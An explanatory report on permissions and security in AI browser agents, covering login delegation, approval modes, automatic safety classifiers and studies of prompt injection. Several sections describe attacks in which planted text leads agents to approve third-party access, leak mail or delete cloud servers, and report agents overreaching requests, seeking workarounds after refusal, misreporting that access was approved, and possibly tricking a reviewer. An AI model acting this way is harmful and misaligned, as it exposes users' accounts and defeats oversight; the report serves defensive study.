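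When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for access. 1Password shows the user the matching saved login, and the user approves it, picks another or refuses. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. 1Password's browser extension then fills in the login and submits the form, and Claude doesn't read the page until that is done. If the login fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude can read the page again. Claude learns which login it used, but not the password or the one-time code.

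1Password does not allow standing approvals for this, so it prompts the user again for every new agent session. Its extension deletes its copy of the login when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. It also records each approval in the account's usage history.

This protects the password well but does much less to limit what the agent does once signed in. That depends on the agent's own safeguards, and 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. The nine-hour limit applies to the stored login, and the website sets how long the resulting session lasts. The link also lets Claude into accounts where the user had been logged out.

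### Six months of small approvals

This invented example shows how access can build up. Hanna manages the office of a small architecture firm and looks after the code for its website. She uses Chrome on a Mac, where she is signed in to Gmail, Drive and GitHub.

| Month | Step taken | Prompt shown | Access added | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installs Claude in Chrome | Chrome's list of extension permissions | Claude can work in the accounts that are open in her browser | Removing the extension |
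| 2 | Connects Gmail and Drive to Claude | Google's consent screens, including permission to send email | Claude can search and send mail and manage files from any device | Disconnecting both in Claude, or removing Claude's access in her Google account |
| 3 | Connects GitHub to Claude | GitHub's authorisation and choice of repositories | Claude can read the files in two repositories without a tab | Disconnecting GitHub in Claude, or revoking and uninstalling the app on GitHub |
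| 4 | Links 1Password and lets Claude sign in to a supplier's portal | A one-time pairing request, then a request for that login | Claude can use the portal in her browser | Signing out of the portal; refusing later requests prevents new logins |
| 5 | Installs the ChatGPT extension, connects Gmail and sets up a task for new invoices | Chrome's list again, then Google's consent screen | ChatGPT can work in her browser, and its task can respond to new mail | Removing the extension for the browser access, and disconnecting Gmail for the rest |
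| 6 | Removes Claude in Chrome | Chrome's request to confirm the removal | None | Not applicable |

None of Hanna's choices was reckless, and she saw a prompt each time. But the prompts may have come from five different companies (Google, GitHub, 1Password, Anthropic and OpenAI), and no single screen shows all the access she has granted. Chrome's extensions page lists the two extensions but not the connectors. Her Google account lists Claude and ChatGPT as apps with access, but not the sessions that the extensions use.

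When Hanna uninstalls the Claude extension in the sixth month, she ends its access through her Chrome tabs, including the supplier's portal, but this doesn't by itself revoke the connectors' tokens. Those tokens belong to the link between her Claude account and Google or GitHub, which doesn't involve Chrome. If she opens Claude on her phone the next day, it can still search her mail and read the two repositories, though she might think she has removed it from her accounts. ChatGPT's invoice task also continues, since she didn't change it.

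OpenAI warns that uninstalling a plugin inside ChatGPT can disconnect every account connected through that plugin. Because of the names, a person who has read this could reasonably but mistakenly expect the same from uninstalling the ChatGPT extension in Chrome, which is separate from those plugins.

To finish removing access, Hanna can disconnect Gmail, Drive and GitHub in Claude's settings. She can also remove access at the provider. Google has a page that lists linked apps, where she can select Claude and then "Remove access". This is safer if she distrusts the vendor or thinks someone else has got into her Claude account, because Google then refuses the token whatever the vendor's software does.

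Neither method deletes what Claude has already read. When Claude uses data from one of Anthropic's Google connectors in a chat, Anthropic stores the data with that chat, so Hanna would have to delete those chats too. If she later disconnects Gmail from ChatGPT, she would need to check her saved memories there as well as her chats. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for data it has already separated from the user's identity.

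## Acting without approval for each step

Hanna's approvals determined which accounts Claude and ChatGPT could use. Separate settings control how often an agent asks before acting in those accounts. Claude's side panel now starts in a mode where an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews most steps.

### How much one "yes" covers

Per-action approval is consent to one particular step. Filing the electricity invoice could take a dozen rounds, so approving every action might mean answering a dozen prompts. A standing permission is consent given once that covers later actions too. Anthropic and OpenAI offer several options between one step and everything:

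| What one approval covers | Where users find it | What the agent still asks about |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Claude: "Allow this time only" | The next action |
| A plan for the whole task | Claude's older side panel: "Approve plan" | Sites outside the plan, downloads, entering sensitive information |
| One site during one chat | OpenAI: allowing the site for the current chat | Other sites, sensitive actions |
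| One site from then on | Claude: "Always allow actions on this site"; OpenAI: always allowing the site | Claude: downloads, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations; OpenAI: sensitive actions |
| All sites | OpenAI: "always allow browser content" | Browsing history, sensitive actions |
| Most actions, with an automatic check | Claude: "Automatically approve" | Steps that the check won't let through, and a few that need consent in every mode |
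| All actions, without that check | Claude: "Skip all approvals" | The few that need consent in every mode |

Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) lists slightly different choices for the October version of OpenAI's extension: allowing a site once, allowing it permanently, or allowing all sites. OpenAI marks the all-sites setting "Elevated Risk". According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, users can review allowed sites in the ChatGPT desktop app's computer-use settings.

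The "sensitive actions" in the table are sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT asks for confirmation before each of these. Before it sends sensitive information, it also explains what it will share, where and why, even if the user has already approved the site. That page covers the desktop app's own browser, but OpenAI says other browser tasks follow the same confirmation rules, so the rules presumably apply to the extension too.

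Users can also set a limit in the request. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, which Rijo reproduces, asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form and stop before submitting it. This limit works only if the model follows the instruction.

Giving an agent permission to work on a site doesn't specify what it may do there. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. Refusing an agent's request doesn't always help, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task. That is useful if the person objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the action itself.

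### From "Ask before acting" to "Automatically approve"

Claude in Chrome originally defaulted to "Ask before acting", which asked for the user's approval, and offered "Act without asking" as the alternative. Anthropic added an option called "Follow a plan" in November 2025, according to its *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025). After the user approved a plan, Claude carried out the whole workflow within it without asking again.

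Anthropic later renamed the two modes "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals", and added a third mode between them, "Automatically approve". An earlier version of Anthropic's permissions guide describes all three modes but doesn't name a default. The newer version says "Automatically approve" is the default in the Cowork side panel.

Anthropic made the same change in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, when new sessions began starting in automatic mode for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. On 22 October, the company announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would follow the next week. Enterprise customers still start in manual mode in most places, but the Chrome side panel starts in automatic mode for them too, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can remove automatic mode.

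The side panel saves the user's last choice, so anyone who prefers manual approval only has to select it once. But "Skip all approvals" also stays on the next time the user opens the panel, even if they selected it just to get through one tedious job.

"Manually approve" has also changed. In the older panel, Claude writes a plan that names the sites it will use, and the user approves it before the work starts. In the Cowork panel, Claude asks before each action instead of presenting a plan for approval. This is stricter but more tiresome, which may push people back to the default. Users can switch to the older panel from the menu.

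### What the automatic check reviews

Claude in Chrome uses two classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one scans incoming content, such as web pages and emails, for prompt injection. Before Claude carries out each action, the other checks it for signs that data is about to leak or that Claude is following someone else's instructions.

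If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it returns to asking about every step. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions and recommends the manual mode for work involving money, important files or messages in the user's name.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the Claude Code version of this check in more detail. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with written reasoning and makes the final decision. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company, and switching off security logs.

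The classifier also has to decide what the user authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent found several jobs running on a shared system, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block this, because the user hadn't identified that job and it might have belonged to a colleague.

In Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the files and pages because attackers can put instructions in them.

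The same approach wouldn't work well in a browser, where a click at some position in a tab could do almost anything. The classifier can have access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy. The screenshot helps the classifier distinguish "Send" from "Cancel", but it can also contain text that an attacker wrote. Anthropic's detailed accuracy figures come from Claude Code, so they don't show how much this affects accuracy in a browser.

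Users can set each connector tool, such as the one that sends email, to "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" or "Blocked". In the automatic mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" gets the check, but a tool set to "Always allow" runs without a prompt or the check unless the connector marks it as destructive. So a person who once chose "Always allow" to stop the prompts has less protection for that tool than someone who left the setting alone. Claude Code avoids part of this problem by ignoring the broadest standing permissions while its automatic mode is on.

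OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in Codex, where a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews the main agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. OpenAI also monitors whether Codex tries to trick the reviewer, and stops the task after repeated denials. The reviewer's role described here covers requests to leave the sandbox, not the extension's questions about websites.

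### What needs consent, or stays prohibited, in every mode

Anthropic applies some rules whichever mode the user selects:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Changing permission settings | Needs explicit permission |
| Granting authorisations | Needs explicit permission |
| Entering potentially sensitive information on a website | Needs explicit permission |
| Purchases, financial transactions and trades | Prohibited |
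| Creating accounts | Prohibited |
| Handling sensitive card or identity data | Prohibited |
| Downloading files from untrusted sources | Prohibited |
| Permanently deleting emails, files or messages | Prohibited |
| Modifying system files | Prohibited |
| Giving investment or financial advice | Prohibited |
| Carrying out instructions found in emails or web content | Prohibited |

Claude also asks before it opens financial sites, and Anthropic blocks adult sites and known piracy sites entirely.

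Anthropic's rules are not entirely consistent. It describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, yet three kinds of action need explicit permission in every mode. Presumably the more specific rule takes precedence. Anthropic's safety page lists entering sensitive data among the things Claude may not do at all, but the permissions guide allows it with consent.

The last prohibition in the table is harder for software to enforce than the rest. Software can often recognise a checkout page, but it is much harder to tell whether Claude is acting on a line in an email or on the user's request. Models can confuse the two, so this rule is more a statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave than a barrier that would stop it. Even a well-designed approval prompt protects the user only while the software around it works, and researchers have found flaws that caused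 approval to fail.

The table does not cover sending email. In the automatic mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless the check flags it, whereas OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks before it sends messages. A Claude user can set the Gmail connector's sending tool to "Always ask". Anthropic cautions that this setting applies only to the chosen tool and that Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. Claude could presumably also still send an email without asking, by pressing the send button in a Gmail tab.

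### Work that continues while nobody is watching

A permission prompt protects the user only if someone is there to read it. Claude can work in its own tabs while the user does something else, and since September 2025 users have been able to turn on notifications for when it finishes or needs permission.

Anthropic also added shortcuts, which are saved prompts that a user can run by typing a slash and choosing one. The older side panel can also record a series of steps for Claude to repeat. The user may not reread a shortcut's instructions before each run, and the page they apply to may have changed. The extension can even run a shortcut on a schedule, without anyone starting it.

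Cowork has a separate scheduler. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains that scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's computer is asleep, and can use the user's connectors and plugins. But tasks that need local files or apps run only on the user's computer. An overnight task that sorts email would therefore normally use the Gmail connector's token, not the Gmail tab in Chrome. A user who sets up a task manually chooses its frequency and approval mode in advance.

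If a scheduled task needs a tool that the user has set to "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. To avoid this, the user can choose "Allow for all scheduled runs". This approves the tool for every future run, so the user gives permission knowing what the task is supposed to do but not what it will read, which may include emails that haven't been written yet.

In a normal session, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. When it runs without an interface, there is no user to ask, so it ends the process instead. Ending a browser task halfway could leave a form half complete or only some messages sent, but it prevents an endless series of attempts.

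Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends starting with simple scheduled tasks, such as summaries, and reviewing the results after each run. It advises against scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases or accesses sensitive files. Users remain responsible for what scheduled tasks do. The advice is sensible, although it excludes many of the chores people most want to automate.

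### Whether people or models catch more

The argument for fewer prompts is that people stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic article put the rate at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

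Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

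The gap is so large that some of it is likely to remain in real use, but probably not all, because the testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

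Too many prompts can also drive people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for a sensible decision, for example because it showed a short command that ran a long script.

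Without an automatic check, then, many users would probably have no check at all. But a standing permission "silently" widens what the user trusts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

The argument against fewer prompts is that the classifier replacing them also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the change's history.

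Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the check with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate, 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The researchers made the permissions in those scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier. Claude Code skips the check for edits inside a project because programmers can usually undo them, but sent emails are harder to undo.

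Not all studies find that people are hopeless at reviewing an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions themselves refused 60% of the overreaching ones they saw in prompts. An automatic mode did no better overall. In the study's initial randomised sample of 94 people, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those with manual review, and 19 points less than those with the automatic mode. Manual review was therefore about 6 points ahead of the automatic mode, the reverse of Anthropic's order, but a gap that small could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

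Anthropic calls its check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The evidence supports using it in place of absent-minded approval, at least for programming, but not in place of careful review. None of these figures measure the Chrome extension, where the actions are clicks on pages instead of commands.

Which actions require approval may matter more than how many prompts the user sees. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvals with a fatigue model in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The exact figure depends on assumptions about fatigue. OpenAI's list of sensitive actions is one attempt to choose which actions should require approval.

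People also seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they want a different result, not because it looks dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. The Cowork side panel has dropped the plan, so its users no longer get the kind of approval prompt that people appear to consider most carefully.

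### When the agent presses "Approve" for someone else

A consent screen relies on the account's owner to press the button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to press it instead. The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They worked on a test server that treated their browser as the user's signed-in session.

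In one scenario, the user only wanted a summary of a page, while the attacker wanted the agent to approve a third-party app's access to the account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, while the attacker wanted the agent to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends information about an account. In both scenarios, the attacker could only place a short note on a page that the agent had to read.

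Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, they didn't attempt the action in any of 92 runs, so they weren't simply inclined to approve whatever they came across.

Hossen then tried two defences:

| Defence | Unauthorised actions completed | Actions completed when the user had asked for them |
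|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that only the user's task can authorise access (Claude Haiku 4.5, app approval) | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Having the service compare each request with the user's task (both models, both scenarios) | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The instruction worked far better on another version of the test pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used standard consent wording and contained labels that revealed each party's role. An attacker would have no reason to include such labels, so a developer who tested only on pages like these could easily overestimate the defence.

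With the second defence, the agents still sent unauthorised requests in every run, 103 over the 70 runs, but the service rejected them all. The comparison has to be specific enough to include which account is involved. When the user's task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and refused in all eight of its runs.

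The attacker's suggestion could still reach the user after the request was blocked. In 49 of the 53 app-approval runs with the second defence, the agent's final summary recommended approving the access as a next step. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who trusted the summary might then approve the access themselves, and the service would have no reason to refuse.

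The perfect attack rate doesn't measure how often the attack would work on commercial extensions. Hossen tested neither Claude in Chrome nor OpenAI's extension, and used one main note for each scenario. An older OpenAI model completed the approval in 4 of 10 runs on the labelled pages, and a less direct note worked less often on Claude Haiku 4.5. The test server also didn't ask for the new login that GitHub requires when someone authorises a third-party app outside its two-hour window.

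Anthropic requires explicit permission for granting authorisations in every mode, a rule aimed at this kind of action. How well it would work depends on what enforces it. A note on a page couldn't override the rule if the extension's code reliably recognised a consent screen and stopped. But if the rule relied on Claude to recognise the situation, it would be closer to the instruction that failed in 7 of 10 runs.

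The service-side check would be hard to introduce on the open web. Google or GitHub would have to know that an agent was using the session, and would need a trustworthy record of what the user had asked for. A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could adopt the check sooner, because it controls both the agents and the applications.

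## Reading one site and acting on another

In Hossen's experiment, a short note on a web page got an agent to approve access to the user's account. Browser makers have spent three decades keeping websites from interfering with one another, mainly through the same-origin policy. The policy still works, but it only restricts the code inside web pages. An agent reads one site and types into another, as a person would, so the policy doesn't stop it.

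### How one site can affect another

When an agent clicks or types in a Gmail tab, Gmail's own code handles the input and contacts Gmail's servers. The browser treats this as ordinary use of Gmail, even if a sentence on a recipe site determined what the agent typed.

Websites' own defences can fail for the same reason. In cross-site request forgery, an older attack, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Many sites therefore put a secret value in their forms and reject requests without it. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading that value. But a hijacked agent fills in the site's real form, which already contains the value. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a 2026 account of attacks on OpenAI's former browser, compares hijacking an agent to cross-site request forgery.

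The number of routes between services grows faster than the number of services. An agent that can reach k services can move data from any of them to any of the other k − 1, which makes k(k − 1) routes. Gmail to GitHub and GitHub to Gmail count separately, because pasting private email into a public repository is a different problem from emailing private code to a stranger. Hanna's Gmail, Drive, GitHub and supplier's portal have 4 × 3 = 12 routes between them. Ten services have 10 × 9 = 90, and an eleventh would add 20 more.

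Most of these routes are harmless, and the user wants some of them. The invoice task needs only the route from Gmail to Drive, but the others stay open while the agent works unless the vendor confines it to the sites the task needs. An attacker's page is another site, so for someone with ten services it adds ten routes through which the attacker's text could affect those services and ten through which their data could reach the attacker.

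### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read content the attacker can write, and be able to send data somewhere the attacker can collect it. Zenity Labs calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and notes that browser agents naturally have all three.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. An agent that reads hostile pages in an empty browser profile has nothing worth stealing. One that works with private files but reads nothing from strangers gets no hostile instructions. One that can't contact the outside world may obey an attacker but still leaks nothing.

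In a browser, these conditions are hard to separate. Gmail alone meets all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Stopping data from leaving is also hard, because an agent can send data to a server just by opening a web address. Sabotage requires fewer of these conditions than theft, because an attacker who wants the agent to delete a file or post a message doesn't need to get any data back.

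The security consultancy Trail of Bits attacked several AI browsers and sorted its results by how information moved between the agent's chat, the AI vendor's servers, the user's websites and the wider internet. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, describes how the damage grows as these movements combine:

| What the attacker could get the agent to do | What Trail of Bits achieved |
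|---|---|
| Read planted text | The agent stated that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Read planted text and change the browser's state | The agent silently logged the user in to an account that the attacker controlled |
| Read planted text and send data out | The agent leaked the contents of the chat |
| Read planted text, fetch private data and send data out | The agent leaked data from another site where the user was logged in |

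Someone logged in to the wrong account could enter private information there, believing the account to be their own. Restricting which sites the agent could contact didn't reliably prevent leaks, because the researchers found indirect channels.

One of the attacks took private data from the same site that displayed the planted text. The researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing the text. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of messages. If the agent could also write on the page, it could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent that version, since everything happens within one origin. Slack, LinkedIn, Reddit, GitHub and many other sites also display text from other users.

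Trail of Bits explains how such attacks work but doesn't name the affected browsers, because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a vendor agree on when to publish. It also gives no success rates.

### Seven products on the same test pages

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven products in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The only extension was Claude in Chrome, then often called Claude for Chrome. The other six were browsers with AI features from their own makers. The University of Washington researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026. Microsoft, which makes one of the seven products, partly supported the work with gifts.

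They asked what each agent read, and whether that included other tabs and embedded frames. A frame is a window inside a page that shows content from another address, such as an advert. They also asked whether the agent could read what the user had typed, act on the page or run its own code there, and whether information from one site stayed in the chat and appeared again on another.

The test pages were on two domains and contained a few sentences about the animals that a fictional Alice liked. The main page mentioned cats, and the frame inside it mentioned horses. If an agent answered that Alice liked cats and horses, it had read both. Other animals appeared only in hidden text, further down the page, or in a version of the page that depended on a cookie. When a product failed a test, the researchers repeated it at least three times in new chats and counted a single success as a pass.

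| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Read a masked password | Typed at the user's request | Followed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, when logged in | Yes | Yes |
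| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The seven products had little in common. Copilot freely read tabs from other sites but seemed not to detect frames within a page. Firefox gave its assistant only the main page's text, and only when the user clicked a button. Claude was the only agent that ran its own JavaScript in pages, including inside frames from other sites. But all seven gave answers that reflected the personalised version of the page.

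For the last column, the researchers asked each agent to do whatever the page said, so this wasn't a full prompt injection, in which the user makes no such request. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused, citing their security rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that more sophisticated wording might still work.

The tests recorded what an agent did, which isn't always what it could do. An agent that lacks access to data can look the same from the outside as one that refuses to leak it. If Copilot never receives a frame's contents, no text on a page can make it leak them, but if Claude refuses an instruction because of its training, an attacker can keep trying other wordings.

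In Atlas's Agent Mode, the researchers used a simplified injection to move data between sites that the browser keeps apart. Data could move in both directions between a page and a frame embedded in it. Moving data from the page to the frame is more worrying in practice because many pages carry adverts, and a malicious advert could collect what the surrounding page shows. The reverse is harder to exploit because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside another site's page.

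Gemini, Claude and Comet met the conditions for the same theft, although the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. An attacker who did find one could also get these agents to act on another site, for example by submitting a form. To show how this might look in Claude, the researchers used instructions in a frame to get it to change the surrounding page. Claude asked the user first and made the change after the user agreed.

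Chat memory can carry false information between sites without any injection. Suppose someone visits a fake bank website and the agent stores the phone number listed there. When the person asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may no longer link the stored number to the fake site. In the tests, Atlas sometimes attributed a stored fact to the wrong page.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI's objection is partly right, since a simplified injection doesn't show that an attacker could hijack an ordinary request. But the design still makes the separation between sites only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

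In an accompanying FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can run code in other sites' pages. They tested it in the mode that acted without asking, so an attacker would have faced more permission prompts in the default mode at the time.

### When a browser bug gives the attacker more than text

Lee and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who exploits a memory bug in the browser to take over the process that displays a malicious page. Chrome runs different sites in separate processes, a design called site isolation, so this attacker normally needs another bug to reach other sites.

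An agent can remove the need for that other bug. Lee and colleagues tested the seven extensions mentioned earlier and two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe. In these products, the background process accepted commands without checking that they came from the user's panel, so a hijacked page process could pose as the panel and give the agent orders. This attack worked on eight of the nine products. It failed on WebPilot because WebPilot does little more than read and summarise pages. All nine exposed some stored data, such as chat histories, email addresses or keys for paid AI services.

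An attacker's access depended on what the agent could do. Through Sider, an attacker could read other sites' pages but not click on them. Through Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, an attacker could also click, type and open addresses. The researchers used BrowserOS to get the summary of an unpublished paper from a test copy of a conference's submission site, and Nanobrowser to send a phishing email from the user's Gmail account.

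These attacks are harder than planting text because the attacker needs a working browser bug. The researchers used known bugs in an older version of Chromium. Such bugs aren't rare. From January 2023 to December 2025, Chrome had on average at least one every two months that let an attacker take over a page's process. Trail of Bits adds that many AI browsers run weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes. An extension in an up-to-date copy of Chrome avoids that delay.

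BrowserOS changed its design substantially after the researchers reported the flaw. But the new version still didn't verify where commands came from, and Lee and colleagues found that an attacker no longer needed the browser bug. The same problem arises when other extensions send commands to an agent that doesn't check who sent them.

### Zenity's demonstrations on five products

Planted text is cheaper than a browser bug, and Zenity has shown how far it can reach. The company published its first attack of this kind, on Perplexity's Comet, on 3 March 2026, according to Zenity (2026). In August it presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* gives an overview, from which these examples come:

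| Product | Where the attacker's text was | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Leaked the Gmail inbox, shared the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and helped the attacker take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Read files on the user's computer and gave the attacker control of a 1Password account |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment under a post on X | Sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts |
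| Chrome with Gemini | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Edge with Copilot | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the user's browsing history |

The user unknowingly starts most of these attacks by asking for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent emails. To do this, the agent has to read the attacker's text. It then merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan and carries out both as if the user had wanted both, which Zenity Labs calls "intent collision". The user may still get the summary they asked for.

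The attack on Claude was worse because Claude could run JavaScript. The same-origin policy treats code running in the Gmail page as Gmail's own. An attacker who controls that code doesn't have to persuade the agent to click through each step. According to Zenity Labs, the attack also got past the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

Zenity Labs considered Atlas the most hardened browser it had tested, but still got past its classifiers and a confirmation step. Atlas's code also blocked the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, and the researchers couldn't get the agent to press it in a couple of days of trying. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which worked because the block didn't cover purchases made through Rufus.

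Anthropic closed Zenity's first report, from December 2025, as "informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a specific fix. It said a further report in January was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" in February 2026 but issued no patch. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that both sets of findings remained unpatched. OpenAI retired Atlas a few days later, but its announcements gave no reason related to this research.

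Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity says it got past that block twice. Google's and Microsoft's responses are less clear. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others called the behaviour intended, but it does not always say which company responded in which way. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports much the same.

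This is arguably not an ordinary bug. Zenity Labs accepts that OpenAI had no single line of code to correct, because the product is meant to read content and act on it. But vendors can still add limits, as Anthropic did later in 2026 when it introduced a check on each action before Claude carries it out.

Zenity has a commercial interest in these results. It announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the presentation, according to CTech. The demonstrations are detailed enough to take seriously as proof that such attacks were possible, but Zenity publishes no success rates.

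### How often attacks succeed in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has published attack rates for Claude since it first released the extension. They have fallen a great deal, but the tests have changed along the way:

| Date | Model | What the test contained | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the research preview | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
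| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker that combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional attackers in 129 web environments, with 10 attempts in each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.8 | An internal test that combined known effective techniques | Not stated | Under 0.08% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
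| August 2026 | Fable 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not stated | 0.3% |

The August 2025 figures are now out of date. Willison (2025) quotes the 23.6% rate from Anthropic's announcement, where it applied to Claude working autonomously. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* gives the count of 29 scenarios and describes one of them, a malicious email with instructions for Claude to delete the user's messages for the sake of "mailbox hygiene". According to That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* (2026), a critical blog post, the rate was 11.2% with the defences Anthropic had at launch.

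In November 2025, Anthropic switched to testing with an attacker that tries many techniques and adapts. It counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Runs in which the agent never opens the page with the planted text therefore don't lower the attack success rate, although in real use, not opening the page would be just as safe as reading the text and ignoring it.

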